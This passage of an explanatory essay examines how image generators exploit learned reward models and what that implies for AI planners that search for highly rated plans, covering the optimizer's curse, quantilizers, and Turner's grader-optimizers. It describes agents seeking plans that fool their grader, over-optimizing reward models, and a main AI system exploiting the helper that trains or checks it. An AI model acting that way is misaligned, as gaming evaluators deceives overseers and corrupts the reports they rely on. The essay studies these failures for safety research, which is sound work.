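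*The Image as Its Own Reward* combines this idea with reinforcement learning. One version starts with PickScore and uses eight reference images per prompt, made by another generator, Qwen-Image. Whenever the trained generator's images score higher on average than the references, the method treats this as a sign of exploitation and retrains the last two layers of PickScore's image encoder to tell the two sets apart.

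Images from this version won 70% of quality comparisons with Flow-GRPO's, even though the two methods' final PickScores were almost the same (22.78 and 22.82). This suggests that retraining the evaluator prevented some exploitation that PickScore doesn't measure. Some of PickScore's bias remained. Compared with the untrained generator's images, the new images won on aesthetics but still lost on quality, which the raters judged by the absence of distortions.

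Another version replaces PickScore with DINOv2 and a small discriminator on top of it. The discriminator scores the whole image and randomly chosen patches, so local defects also affect the score. Raters preferred the resulting images to those from the generator without this training on quality, match to the prompt and aesthetics, where the win rate was 72%.

Such an evaluator, though, measures resemblance to the references. If training succeeded completely, generated and reference images would have the same distribution, $D^*$ would be ½ everywhere, and the generator would get no training signal for improving beyond the references. When the references were anime, the same method turned a general-purpose generator into one that draws anime. Someone therefore has to choose references that have the intended quality, and any flaw the references share becomes part of the target.

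### Checks for known exploits

ArtifactReward checks only for structural defects. Ban and colleagues built a broader set of checks for FLUX.2, one of the larger open image generators, and used a black-box method to train it on those checks together with a preference model.

A language model turned each training prompt into an average of about 18 yes/no questions on whether the requested content was present, and a vision-language model answered them for each generated image. Other questions covered things that should be absent, such as extra objects in a picture meant to be minimal. These were used only for prompts that leave little room for invention, because a painting of a country road, for example, may well include flowers that nobody requested. Restricting the questions this way raised the win rate over the untrained generator from 60.5% to 64.2% with Gemini as the judge, and from 52.0%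 to 58.1% with PickScore as the preference model.

They then examined 205 failures of the trained model and found two recurring exploits, garbled text that nobody had requested and the drift toward photorealism described earlier. They wrote a detector question for each and trained the generator again. Let $z$ be an image's preference score relative to the batch average, and let $v$ be 1 if a detector finds an exploit and 0 if not. The preference part of the reward becomes

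$$\bar z = z - v\,\max(z,0).$$

The veto reduces any positive score, such as +2, to 0 if the image contains garbled text. It leaves negative scores unchanged and gives no bonus to images that pass. Ban and colleagues designed it this way so that satisfying the detectors would not become a goal in itself. The veto had a win rate of 63.5%, compared with 52.6% when they added the detector result to the reward as a separate term. With PickScore as the preference model, the win rates were 57.1% for the veto and 41.9% for the separate term.

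But the 63.5% reached with detectors is no better than the 64.2% that the same recipe reached without them. The detectors changed the reasons for success more than the amount. Clean text accounted for 9% of wins with detectors, up from 3% without them, while other strengths declined. The model trained without detectors clearly lost to the untrained model on 204 prompts, and the model trained with them clearly lost on 234, but only 92 of these prompts were the same.

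Averaging the two models' LoRA weights helped because the models had different weaknesses. Averaging keeps changes that both models learned and halves those that only one learned. The averaged model's win rate was 66.0%. Averaging two checkpoints from the same run gave 64.4%, so most of the benefit came from the difference between the recipes. Averaging across recipes had a larger effect with PickScore, raising the win rate to 62.6% from 58.1% and 57.1%.

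The averaged model gained 69 points in its Arena rating, but the model without detectors had already gained about 57. The 12-point difference is smaller than the final rating's margin of error, which is about 13 points. Most of the improvement came from the preference model and the questions about each prompt rather than the detectors. The same recipe without detectors also improved another generator, Ideogram 4, where the team saw no clear exploits and added no detectors.

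Such checks catch an exploit only after people have noticed and described it, and only if the vision-language model can recognize it. New training can produce exploits that nobody has listed yet.

### Which methods depend on the gradient

RSA-FT is the only one of these methods that specifically targets the gradient. In its published form, it changes only the derivative that the generator receives and leaves every image's score unchanged, so best-of-N selection with the same reward model would pick the same images. Kim and Sim suggest extending the idea to reinforcement learning, which would mean scoring altered copies of each image. Without the gradient, finding the worst nearby copy takes many more evaluations. Averaging over a few random copies takes fewer evaluations but is a weaker substitute.

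Adversarial training lies in between. It changes the scores themselves, so it affects every optimizer, but it protects mainly against small coordinated changes to many pixels. An optimizer rarely finds those without the gradient, unless it can make very many evaluations. The remaining methods apply to either kind of optimizer, and each leaves a different kind of error:

| Method | Helps without gradient access? | What can still go wrong |
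|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Partly | Large visible exaggerations |
| RSA-FT | Not as published | Errors with a steady slope |
| Early stopping, weight scaling, KL penalty | Yes | The same exploits, later or weaker |
| GARDO | Yes | Errors that its evaluators share |
| Several evaluators | Yes | Shared errors and poor evaluators |
| Retraining against references | Yes | Flaws in the references |
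| Checks for known exploits | Yes | Exploits that nobody has listed |

For oversaturated colours, missing backgrounds and unrequested photorealism, the choice between gradient and black-box training therefore matters less than whether the fault can be found using a different evaluator, a set of reference images or a human reviewer. A smoother gradient or a KL penalty adds no information that would identify these faults.

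## What the image cases imply for AI systems that search for highly rated plans

A planning system has to tell good plans from bad ones. One way is to train an evaluator on human judgements and search for plans that it rates highly. If the search exploits the evaluator's mistakes, the resulting plan could do much more harm than a bad image. People can see an evaluator's mistakes in images, so a dispute about how far to trust such planners has relied partly on images of faces as evidence.

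### What faces were supposed to show

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, used faces to argue that a learned model of human values might be good enough. She was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2009 argument that value is fragile. If a description of what people want leaves out boredom, for example, the best future by that description might be one perfect moment repeated forever.

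Grace replied that faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose no longer looks like a face, but networks trained on photographs still generate faces with noses. She showed eight unselected pictures from a website of generated faces, and all of them looked normal, although she had once seen one made of neon green goo. People make such omissions when they work from memory, as when a child draws a face without a nose or someone writes down human values and leaves out boredom. Training on many examples leads to smaller errors, and she suspected that a future shaped by values slightly different from her own would still be good.

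Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". A planner would look for the plan with the highest score, so the fair comparison is with the image a face evaluator scores highest.

Other participants objected that face generators draw samples from a learned distribution rather than maximizing a face score. One participant fed the face generator StyleGAN2 its single most probable input, a vector of zeros, and got an ordinary human face. Defenders of Soares's point answered that a planner doesn't want the most probable output either. Someone who needs an excellent essay, for example, has little use for the most probable one, and has to recognize excellence reliably enough to search for it.

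The image evidence supports both Grace, who was describing a generator, and Soares, who was describing an evaluator. Modern generators produce convincing faces. But in experiments by Fel and colleagues, removing each restraint on the search raised the classifier's logit and moved the image further from real photographs. So the highest-scoring image is still not a natural one, even though restrained searches now produce recognizable pictures.

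The website's generator is a GAN, so its training used a face evaluator, the discriminator. Ege Erdil, who was less worried about AI than Grace but found her argument unconvincing, pointed out that nobody makes faces by freezing the discriminator and optimizing an image against it, because people know it would fail. It would probably fail because training hardly constrains the discriminator's score far from both real and generated faces. The best discriminator is $p_{\text{ref}}/(p_{\text{ref}}+p_\theta)$, and in that region the densities of real faces, $p_{\text{ref}}$, and generated faces, $p_\theta$, are both practically zero.

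Preference models are a closer analogy for human values than face generators are, and they do leave out something comparable to the nose. HPSv2 could not reliably tell a clean image from one with a duplicated limb, although an existing vision-language model usually could when Hong and colleagues asked it a well-worded question. So the knowledge existed in a trained network, but the score generators were optimizing didn't reflect it. Several participants similarly expected advanced AI to understand human values well and doubted that its goals would depend on that understanding.

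The pessimistic argument can be set out as four premises:

1. A useful planner has to optimize against an evaluator.
2. Learned evaluators have errors.
3. A strong search finds those errors.
4. A prior over plans prevents this only by ruling out new kinds of plan.

Nobody in the dispute seriously denied that evaluators have errors, and every evaluator tested on images had some. The other premises need more care.

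### Whether a planner needs an evaluator

Grace doubts that useful systems have to be maximizers. She imagines a house-tidying robot made up of a huge number of fixed responses, such as moving north when it is in the hallway. It would reliably tidy the house without searching for new ways to do it. She also argues that if maximizers tend to cause damage, customers will prefer systems that pursue goals less single-mindedly.

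A system can also imitate people by sampling from the distribution of actions they would take in a given situation. Erdil objects that such a system repeats people's mistakes and, however fast it runs, never produces an idea that people wouldn't have had.

Image generators are useful without an evaluator, but mild optimization, such as selecting images with PickScore or using weak classifier-free guidance, makes them noticeably better. The premise that planners need optimization is therefore plausible if it means mild optimization, but the image evidence gives no reason to think they need extreme optimization. How much they need depends on how far the desired plans are from anything the system would propose without it.

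### How strong a search has to be

Choosing the option with the highest of several imperfect estimates favours options that were overestimated, so the chosen option is usually worse than its estimate. This is called the *optimizer's curse*, and its size depends on how many options one compares and how large the rarest errors are.

Suppose each plan's score is its true value plus an error, both drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On average, half of the winner's score is then real, and comparing more plans always helps. Now suppose that one plan in 10,000 is an exploit, which scores 10 whatever it is worth:

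| Plans compared | Chance that an exploit wins | Average true value if exploits are worth 0 | Average true value if exploits are worth −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 1.76 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 2.07 | −7.4 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.00 | −62 |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | 0.00 | −100 |

When exploits are merely worthless, results improve as the system searches up to about 1,000 plans and then get worse. Gao and colleagues measured a similar rise and fall in language models. When exploits are disastrous, the best amount of search is much smaller. Erdil made a related point about stakes. If a face generator fails once in a million images, the failure does almost no harm, and its developers can study and fix it. A low average error rate is not as reassuring when a single decision can do enormous harm.

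The image experiments support the premise that strong search finds errors, whether or not it uses the gradient. They also show that the number of plans compared at the end can be a misleading measure of search. In the table, exploits stay at one in 10,000 because the source of plans never changes. Reinforcement learning does change the source. DDPO, for example, made aesthetic scores typical that had been almost unreachable before training. If training has made exploits similarly common among the plans a system proposes, comparing only three plans offers little protection.

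Capping the score removes the reward for extreme plans, but it doesn't separate good plans from bad ones among the top-rated. Grounding DINO, for example, usually gave clean and defective images the same score, so a generator trained on it was rarely penalized for deformed bodies.

### What a prior rules out

A prior over plans is a probability distribution that measures how ordinary each plan is. A *quantilizer* uses this prior by picking at random from the top-scoring share $q$ of the plans in it. If exploits have probability $p$ under the prior, the quantilizer picks one with probability at most $p/q$. With the numbers above and $q=1\%$, this bound is 1%, regardless of computing power. The average true value of the chosen plan is about 1.87 if exploits are worth 0 and 0.87 if they are worth −100.

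The guarantee depends on the quality of the prior. Erdil worried that a prior learned from human behaviour would give a fair amount of probability to dangerous actions such as building a powerful maximizer, because people might well try that. Critics also objected that a prior makes a system safer by keeping its plans typical. One of them argued that most good futures would probably look strange to people today, so a system that stays close to familiar plans can't reach them.

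The image evidence suggests that this premise is partly wrong. First, a prior can fail even where little is new. In the two-variable example of guidance, the prior suppressed the noise-like pattern but let saturation rise to absurd levels. Second, avoiding exploits doesn't always reduce novelty. In He and colleagues' counting experiment, a generator had to draw more objects than any training prompt requested. Disagreement among evaluators supplied information that the prior lacked, and the generator succeeded about four times as often when the penalty applied only to images with such disagreement as when a strong penalty applied to every image.

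It also matters whether the prior is applied to each step of a plan or to the whole plan. A plan of 20 steps, each with a probability of 0.1 given the steps before it, has a probability of $10^{-20}$. A limit on how unusual each step may be would allow this plan, but a limit on how unusual the whole plan may be might forbid it. Allowing unusual combinations of ordinary parts leaves room for both invention and exploits. Hong and colleagues' training produced one such combination, a human body with a bear's head.

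### Guiding a generator toward faces it has never seen

One participant predicted that if someone trained a diffusion model on every kind of image except those with faces, then guided it with a face classifier, getting good faces that aren't nightmarish would be "really fiddly or impossible".

A short calculation makes the difficulty clearer. Guidance aims, at least approximately, at the prior multiplied by $e^{\beta s}$, where $s$ is the score. Let the prior give probability $p_f$ to good faces and $p_n$ to nightmarish ones. After guidance, the odds of a good face are

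$$\frac{p_f}{p_n}\,e^{\beta(s_f-s_n)} .$$

Suppose a model trained without faces gives good faces a probability of $10^{-12}$ and gives nightmarish ones, assembled from textures and parts of other things, a probability of $10^{-6}$. If the classifier is 99% confident about the good faces and 95% confident about the nightmarish ones, its log-probabilities for the two differ by only 0.041. Making the two equally likely would require a guidance scale $\beta$ of about 335, whereas Dhariwal and Nichol used scales of around 1 to 10. If the classifier is more confident about the nightmarish faces, raising $\beta$ makes them even more likely relative to the good ones.

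None of the guidance experiments described earlier removed a subject from the training data in this way, but several are relevant to the prediction. When Clark and colleagues rewarded a generator for pictures of other animals that a classifier labelled as cats, it mostly added cat-like textures. That generator had been trained on many pictures of cats, so one trained on none would presumably do no better under the same reward.

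"Impossible" is too strong, because optimizing an image against some evaluators can produce a recognizable subject without a generator. Fort and Whitaker did this with CLIP, Santurkar and colleagues did it with an adversarially trained classifier, and Shen and colleagues got rougher results with a classifier trained on noisy images. An ordinary classifier failed in Shen and colleagues' test. The prediction is therefore probably right for an ordinary face classifier and doubtful for a robust one. Even a robust classifier might produce a face that is recognizable but couldn't pass for a photograph.

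### Planning by diffusion

The main optimistic proposal in the thread was to plan the way diffusion models draw. A plan here is a trajectory $\tau$, a sequence of actions and predicted situations. A diffusion model learns which trajectories are realistic, an evaluator judges how good they are, and sampling combines the two:

$$p(\tau\mid\text{good})\;\propto\;p(\tau)\,p(\text{good}\mid\tau).$$

This applies Bayes' rule as classifier guidance does, but to trajectories instead of images. The training trajectories can come from simulations in a learned world model as well as from human behaviour, so the planner isn't restricted to what people have already done. Shen and colleagues' guided generator of human movement is a small-scale example, though its evaluator was a hand-written formula.

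The proposal's defender thought Soares was worried about the wrong failure. A grotesque face corresponds to an unrealistic plan, which would not work. The dangerous failure would be a realistic picture of a corpse when someone had asked for a happy person. That happens when the generator becomes much better than the evaluator, and the proposed remedy is to keep retraining the evaluator alongside the generator and to test the system in sealed simulations.

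Failures of this kind do occur in images. Zhai and colleagues, for example, found a highly rated picture that lacked the requested fly. Whether unrealistic plans are harmless is less clear. If a robot's model of the world omits a glass door, a route through the door may get the best score, and a robot following that route would hit the door.

Retraining the evaluator has worked for images. GANs depend on it, and updating PickScore led to images that people preferred. But in those cases someone could supply good reference images. A planner that invents new kinds of plan soon runs out of references, and people then have to judge the plans themselves. One critic expected trouble even if perfect human labellers replaced the learned evaluator, because a system that optimizes for their approval can produce an outcome that only looks good. Making it harder to deceive the labellers than to do the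 task would solve this, but hard tasks would then need very good inspectors.

Networks could recognize images well long before other networks could generate them. The defender took this as some reason to hope that judging plans may also prove easier than producing them. But recognizing what a picture contains is different from judging its quality, and HPSv2's failure to detect deformed limbs suggests that generators had already advanced beyond what it could judge.

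### Agents that aim at the grade

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, would abandon this design. He calls an evaluator of plans a *grader*, and an agent whose main aim is a high grade a *grader-optimizer*. He objects that if a grader estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce, the agent's aim is a high estimate, and diamonds are only a means to it. The agent therefore has a reason to look for plans that fool the grader.

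He illustrates this with two children. One wants to do whatever his mother would judge to be hard work and good behaviour, and the other wants to work hard and behave well. At first they act alike. As the first child gets cleverer, he notices that his model of his mother gives higher scores to plans that keep him near the gym teacher she has a crush on. With enough intelligence, he finds some absurd action that his model scores at ten million points instead of the usual eight or nine. The second child has no reason to search for such actions.

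Turner was about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an agent of comparable intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter than the agent. He doesn't object to all evaluation of plans. He doesn't count someone who thinks of three ways to spend an afternoon and picks the one that sounds most fun as a grader-optimizer. He also accepts using grades as rewards in training, because an agent shaped by rewards need not end up wanting them.

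The main reply was that instilling values runs into a similar difficulty. The mother still has to teach the second child to value working hard, and she might instead raise one who values difficult challenges, and so enrols in ever harder courses and gets ever worse marks. A critic argued that Turner had compared a flawed grader with perfectly instilled values, and that the comparison should depend on the size of each error. If someone's judgement of plans is close enough to what they really want, an agent that searches for plans they would rate highly could do better than one with badly instilled values.

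Turner answered that values don't have to be perfect. A fanatic who prefers pink diamonds and one who prefers white diamonds would both make diamonds if they became superintelligent, but an agent that wants high diamond estimates would not. He added that an agent with real values would try to avoid plans that trick it, since being tricked would keep it from getting what it wants. Two objections are hard to dismiss. The agent decides what counts as a trick, so it may see a clever idea where its designers would see a loophole. And people, who have values and consider few plans, still talk themselves into cults and destructive ideologies.

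Image generators offer a rough test, although they have no wants. Optimizing the noise for each picture is like grader-optimization, because the evaluator directs a new search every time. Fine-tuning is more like instilling values, since the finished generator runs without the evaluator. DRaFT's generators kept their evaluators' biases, so removing the evaluator after training doesn't remove its errors, as Turner's critics would expect. In Turner's favor, the fine-tuned generator doesn't search for new exploits. Its pictures don't become more extreme as it makes more of them, while a noise search gets further from ordinary pictures the longer it runs. This difference could matter a great deal for a planner that searches for much longer in use than it did in training.

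### Where plans differ from images

Plans are harder to check than generated images for two reasons. A person can see the whole image being judged, but a plan's consequences are spread over time, and some never become visible. A planner also needs a model to predict those consequences, and a search can exploit errors in the model's predictions as well as in the evaluator.

Tiny changes are thought to fool image classifiers because hundreds of thousands of invisible adjustments add up. Plans written in words are discrete, which removes this cause. A 500-word plan has only 500 words to change, and replacing one usually alters the meaning. A network does turn words into vectors, so a gradient exists, but it predicts the effect of swapping a word poorly because the swap is a large step. Exploitation is still possible with discrete text. Gao and colleagues' language models over-optimized their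 reward models using only the scores, without gradients from them. A robot's movements are continuous, so the image results may carry over to them more directly.

An agent may also have no access to its evaluator's gradient, particularly if the evaluator is a person or belongs to another company. In the image cases, lacking the gradient mostly slowed exploitation. Exploitation then depends on how many scored attempts the agent gets. Reinforcement learning on images used hundreds to millions of attempts, so an agent that submits ten plans a day for approval would learn the evaluator's weaknesses slowly by trial and error.

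A capable agent might not need trial and error to find an exploit. The first child in Turner's story searches against his own model of his mother, without asking her anything. Similarly, an agent could use what it knows about how an evaluator was trained to work out which mistakes the evaluator is likely to make. None of the image optimizers could do this, so we can't use their results to estimate how quickly such an agent would find an exploit. The same understanding would let an agent recognize a mistaken high score and discard the plan, if it wanted to.

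Incentives also differ. FAR AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) discusses when a main AI system would exploit a learned "helper" that trains or checks it. Exploitation is more likely if the helper provides the training signal or if the main system is aware of its own situation. It also depends on the main system's ability, including how much computing power it can devote to finding an exploit. Exploitation is less likely if the main system's goal has little to do with the helper's output, as when the helper is a tool that inspects a network for hidden goals. FAR AI suggests that, in the best case, developers could steer the optimization away from potentially adversarial inputs.

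By this standard, nearly all the image experiments had bad incentives, because the evaluator's score was all or much of the objective. The exceptions are the held-out evaluators, which nobody optimized against and often revealed the exploitation. The image results are therefore most relevant to planners that train on an evaluator's score or search for plans that score highly. They are much less relevant when an evaluator only checks finished plans from a system that has no incentive to score well.
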